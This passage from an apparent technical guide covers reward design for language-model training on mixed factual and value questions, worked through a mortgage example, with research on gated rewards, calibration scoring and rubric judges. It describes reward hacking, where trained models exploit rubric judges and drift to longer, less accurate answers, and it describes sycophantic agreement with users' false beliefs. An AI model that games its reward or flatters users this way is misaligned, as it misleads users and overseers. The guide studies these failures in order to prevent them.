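Suppose a user has $50,000, enough to pay off a 3 percent mortgage, and could instead keep the money in an account that pays 4.5 percent after tax. The user tells a chatbot that paying off the mortgage would save more. In the first year, paying it off would save $1,500 in interest, while the account would earn $2,250. The user would therefore be $750 better off keeping the money in the account, if its rate holds for the year. Tax relief on the mortgage or a fee for early repayment would widen the gap.

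The user is wrong about the arithmetic but may still be right to repay, because people differ on whether being free of debt is worth giving up $750 a year. An approval reward could favor an answer that confirms the user's mistake, and an answer key with "keep the savings" as the correct answer would apply one judgment of what freedom from debt is worth to everyone.

A split reward can treat the two parts differently:

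reward = gate × highest weighted score under any accepted weighting

The gate is 1 if the answer gives the $750 difference correctly and makes no other factual error, and 0 otherwise. Raters then score how well the answer serves someone who wants the best return and someone who wants to be free of debt. Suppose the designer accepts two weightings of these scores, 80/20 and 20/80. The table shows the rewards for four answers and how often a model would give each after training at β = 5. The last column shows the result if the designer accepted only the weighting that puts 80 percent on return.

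| Answer | Gate | Score for return | Score for freedom from debt | Reward | Share before training | Share after training | Share after training, one weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying saves more, so repay | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 40% | 1% | 2% |
| Saving earns $750 more, so save | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 20% | 37% | 53% |
| Saving earns $750 more, but being free of debt may be worth it | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 20% | 37% | 9% |
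| Saving earns $750 more, and here is what each choice offers | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 20% | 25% | 36% |

Both versions nearly eliminate the wrong answer, but only the version with two weightings keeps the two recommendations equally common. Averaging the 80/20 and 20/80 weightings, instead of taking the highest score, would produce a single 50/50 weighting and favor the answer that covers both choices. A designer may want that result but should choose it deliberately.

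If the user says that being free of debt matters most, the reward should use only weightings consistent with that. Following a stated priority isn't sycophancy, because the $750 stays the same whatever the user prioritizes.

The gate has to require the key fact as well as the absence of errors, because otherwise an answer could pass by giving no figures. It also has to withhold all credit from answers that fail. If correctness added 1 point and approval could add 1.5, a pleasing wrong answer could outscore a correct but dull one. Someone still has to decide which sentences state facts, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. This is usually easier, since "saving earns $750 more" is plainly factual even though "should I repay?" is not.

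### Scoring stated probabilities

The mortgage question also contains a fact that nobody knows yet, which is whether the account will still pay more than 3 percent after tax in a year's time. The model can state a probability, and the designer can score it when the year is over. A common method is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Written as a reward, it is

reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

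The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is 70 percent. A model that says 70 percent earns 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't, or 0.79 on average. Saying either 100 percent or 40 percent earns 0.70 on average. The model therefore does best by giving the probability the evidence supports, which a simple penalty on overconfidence doesn't ensure.

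Squaring the distance between the stated probability and the outcome is important. If the reward were 1 minus the unsquared distance and the true probability were 70 percent, saying 70 percent would earn 0.58 on average and saying 100 percent would earn 0.70, so training would push the model toward false certainty.

The method also needs many questions. On events with a 70 percent chance, a model that always assigns them 100 percent outscores a calibrated model 70 percent of the time and falls behind only because it loses so many points when it is wrong.

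A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on questions that are already settled, but the answers must have become known after the model's training text ends, or the model could remember them. The developer hopes the habit will carry over to questions such as whether there was ever life on Mars, but it may not, because questions that get settled quickly may differ from those that stay open. No outcome will settle the value of being free of debt, so a designer shouldn't score a probability for it.

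Approval is a poor substitute for outcomes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five publicly available reward models on questions with known answers. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was stated with doubt. A model trained on such rewards would learn not to express its uncertainty.

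Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to hedging and removing it. In one reward model, a related correction for stated confidence raised the correlation between preferred confidence and actual correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but at full strength it made two other reward models worse.

### Combining a checker with a reward model

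The gate in the mortgage example has a practical weakness. Common training methods have a model answer the same prompt several times and compare the answers. If every answer contains an error, the gate gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, developed a method called HERO for this problem in mathematics. A rule-based checker first accepts or rejects each answer by comparing it with a reference. A reward model then ranks the answers within each group, and two formulas confine its influence to narrow bands:

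reward of a rejected answer = −a + 2a × position

reward of an accepted answer = (1 − b) + 2b × position

An answer's position runs from 0 for the lowest reward-model score in its group to 1 for the highest. Suppose a and b are both 0.05, and three rejected answers have reward-model scores of −2, 0 and 6. Their rewards are −0.05, −0.025 and 0.05. If two accepted answers score 1 and 5, they get 0.95 and 1.05. The rejected answer that scored 6, the highest of the five, still earns far less than either accepted answer. Rejected answers always earn less than accepted ones as long as a + b is below 1.

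Tao and colleagues wanted to use both a rule-based checker and a reward model because the two make different errors. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check automatically, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but missed about a third of the correct ones. A reward model with a low cutoff recognized 92 percent of the correct answers but accepted 46 percent of the wrong ones.

They trained a small model on 2,000 easily checked problems and tested it on two sets that are harder to check. It averaged 66.3 percent with HERO, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. When the training problems were also hard to check, HERO's lead over the better alternative shrank to about two points. Adding only HERO's ranking of wrong answers to the checker's verdicts raised the score on harder-to-check problems from 62.2 to 68.4. Using a reward model ten times as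 large made little difference.

HERO was tested only on mathematical and scientific problems with reference answers, not on contested questions. Tao and colleagues call a problem "hard to verify" when its answer can take many forms, not when the answer is unknown. The design would suit the mortgage question if the checker looked only at the arithmetic. Its weighting would need care, though, because HERO gives up to twice the normal weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary most. Reward models often score one answer clearly higher even where people are divided, so this could give extra weight to contested prompts.

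### Comparing pieces of writing

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with creative writing in *Writing-Zero*. Their reward model, developed at Alibaba, reads two pieces of writing, lists principles that suit the request, writes a critique and gives each piece a score from 0 to 10. During training, the language model writes several responses to a request, and the method picks one at random as the reference. Every response that scores higher than the reference gets a reward of 1, and the others get −1.

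On Jia and colleagues' own test of 211 writing requests, the model trained this way scored 3.84, compared with 1.23 before training and 2.83 for a model trained with an ordinary reward model. The model trained with the ordinary reward model began giving some gibberish responses early in training, yet it got the highest score of any model, 8.87, on a public writing benchmark.

Human readers saw smaller differences. They compared 166 pairs of responses. One response in each pair came from another version of the method, built on a model that could already write well, and the other came from a counterpart trained on the ordinary reward. The readers called 120 pairs equal, and preferred the new method's response in 28 and the counterpart's in 18, a gap that chance could easily produce.

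Jia and colleagues' reward model learned from human preferences, so it still gives an approval reward, although they describe their method as turning subjective assessments into "verifiable rewards". The model agreed with people's choices on only 57.5 percent of pairs in one test set of creative writing. They filtered its training data for pairs with a clear winner, which probably removed many of the cases where readers would disagree.

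They didn't test contested questions or measure whether the writing stayed varied. If the judge always prefers rhyme, an unrhymed poem about a goldfish can never beat a rhymed one, and training will make unrhymed poems rare. More careful comparisons make the judgments more reliable, but they don't protect styles the judge likes less.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a prompt, each with a weight. A judge model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) places rubrics between rigid automatic checks and a single overall score. That makes them an obvious choice for mixed tasks, but their scores can be wrong on factual points.

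In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with rubric rewards and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three leading models from different companies. With a weak training judge in medicine, all three models rejected 39 percent of the criteria the judge newly credited early in training and 65 percent at the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

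The problem persisted with the stronger judge. When the three models compared answers from before and after training, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of medical prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics, which gave about 90 percent of the weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6 percent to things it should avoid, including errors. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. This evidence is correlational, and each setup had only one training run. The team compared the three judges with human graders on individual criteria, so the judges' overall preferences are less well supported.

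A rubric for the mortgage question could go wrong in the same way. If the arithmetic is one of ten equal criteria, an answer that wrongly says repaying saves more can still earn 90 percent of the reward by mentioning emergency funds, tax and peace of mind. Correct arithmetic should therefore be a requirement for earning the reward, separate from the weighted criteria.

Two newer methods change the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores all answers to a prompt on the same random subset of criteria, which makes it harder for the model to earn rewards with a fixed template. A designer who used it here should exempt the gate, or the subset would sometimes omit the factual check. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the model's errors while keeping the rubric's original requirements, and gives explicit credit for supported claims.

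Both methods address ways of gaming a rubric, not the choice of whose priorities go into it. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test contested questions separately either. A rubric with one fixed set of weights imposes one answer on an evaluative question, even if the judge applies every criterion perfectly.

### Why the trained model needs checking

A designer who finds a bias will usually correct the reward, for example with the agreement penalty described earlier. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that such a correction can replace one bias with another. They trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for length. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training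 without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty seems to be the cause. Plausibly, it discourages expressions of doubt because they make answers longer.

The model's accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed the damage. The rate at which the model gave in to users didn't change significantly either. The experiment used one language model with 3 billion parameters and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

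Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere or went too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the trained model gives new answers that aren't in the set. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the model's answers after training, and repeating the test with at least two different starting models.

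### Reversing the user's view

The first check for whether a model treats facts as matters of taste is to change what the user believes and see whether the facts in the answer change. A tester can write four versions of the mortgage prompt, in which the user believes either that repaying leaves them with more money or that saving does, and wants either the best return or freedom from debt. The $750 difference should be the same in all four answers. The recommendation can depend on what the user wants, but it shouldn't depend on their beliefs about the arithmetic.

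A developer can run a similar test on the reward model before training starts. Fein and colleagues took questions that each of their five reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favored that suggestion between 23.7 and 63.3 percent of the time.

The test should include users who are right, because a model that always contradicts its users would pass a test made up only of false beliefs. When Fein and colleagues had the user suggest the correct answer, the reward models agreed between 60.2 and 99.6 percent of the time, although they had picked that answer without the suggestion. The correction that worked for hedging failed here because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

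### Comparing approval with verified accuracy

When facts are slow to check, the developer can set aside a sample of prompts, record how much raters like the answers, and pay specialists to determine later which answers were correct. The program with the possible security flaw, for example, could be fully audited after the raters have finished. Rising approval from one stage of training to the next is a warning sign if verified accuracy stays flat or falls.

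Small samples can miss this. Suppose accuracy falls from 70 to 66 percent. With 200 separately sampled answers at each stage, chance alone typically produces differences of about 5 points, so the fall would be hard to distinguish from chance. Sampling 2,000 answers at each stage would be enough to detect it.

A cheaper version uses a second, stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues did this, and *Rubric Dropout* has a training judge and a stronger judge grade the same answers at regular intervals. Comparing their grades can reveal that the model is exploiting the training judge's weaknesses, but not errors that both judges share. Both judges may also be unable to determine whether the program has a flaw. For those questions, checking a few hundred answers slowly may be more useful than having a judge grade a million quickly.

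### Looking for positions that disappear

To check whether training has imposed one answer to a question, the developer first needs a list of the positions informed people hold on it. The developer then asks the model the question many times, before and after training, without stating a preference, and counts how often each position appears. An answer that fairly presents two positions counts for both. Distributional reward models, which predict how opinions are spread, could help choose which questions to test.

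The number of repetitions also matters. If a position appears in 10 percent of a model's answers, there is about a 12 percent chance that a set of 20 answers won't include it, but only about a 0.5 percent chance with a set of 50.

The shares don't have to match public opinion, but it is worrying if a position with substantial support almost never appears, or if the model makes a weak case for it when a user asks. The second problem requires a different test, and the best-known examples come from politics.

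### Tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test uses pairs of prompts with opposing political leanings and measures, among other things, how well a model engages with each side and how often it refuses. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 94 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

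Small differences between those scores mean little, because they depend on the grader. Claude models did the grading. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 also graded a sample of 250 prompts, and its grades differed most from Claude's on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to make Claude more even-handed, so a good score for Claude partly measures what training rewarded.

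OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. When the models were biased, they mostly expressed personal opinions, gave lopsided coverage or escalated the user's language. OpenAI says GPT-5 showed 30 percent less bias than its earlier models. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* points out that no outside party reviewed the evaluation, and that all the prompts were in American English and about US issues.

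A test for disappearing positions should catch something close to lopsided coverage. Paired prompts can miss lopsided coverage because each prompt names a side. A model could argue well for both sides on request and still present only one when the prompt names neither.

On factual questions such as the cause of global warming, a high score for even-handedness could also reflect false balance. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) says political answers should be "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced". A test of balance measures only the last of these, so a developer should report it with a test of accuracy on the same topics.

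### When to reopen the classification

A bad result on one of these checks may mean that training went wrong or that the designer misjudged the task. If a model trained on an answer key still repeats a user's false belief, the reward needs fixing, but the task is still factual. A model can also drop a position for a good reason, as when it stops making the false claim that muscle turns into fat.

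| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Reversing the user's belief changes a checkable claim, and the task has an approval reward | Reopen: separate the claim and put it behind a gate |
| Approval rises while verified accuracy falls, and the task has an approval reward | Reopen: at least part of the task is factual |
| A supported position disappears, and specialists can show the error in it | Keep the answer key |
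| A supported position disappears, and specialists agree on the facts but defend it by their priorities | Reopen: the answer key is probably deciding a question of value |
| New evidence weakens the designated answer | Keep the task factual, but replace the key with scored probabilities |
| The gate keeps blocking answers because of their recommendations, not their facts | Reopen the split: the gate contains a value judgment |

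The designer can decide in advance how strong a finding must be to justify changing the reward. For the task with a 0.69 probability of being evaluative (odds of 2.25 to 1) and the costs of 4, 1 and 0.5, the mixed reward remains the best choice until the odds rise above 7 to 1 or fall below 1 to 1. A new, independent finding therefore justifies switching to an approval reward only if it is more than 3.1 times as probable for an evaluative task as for a factual one. It justifies switching to an answer key only if it is more than 2.25 times as probable for a factual task as for an evaluative one.
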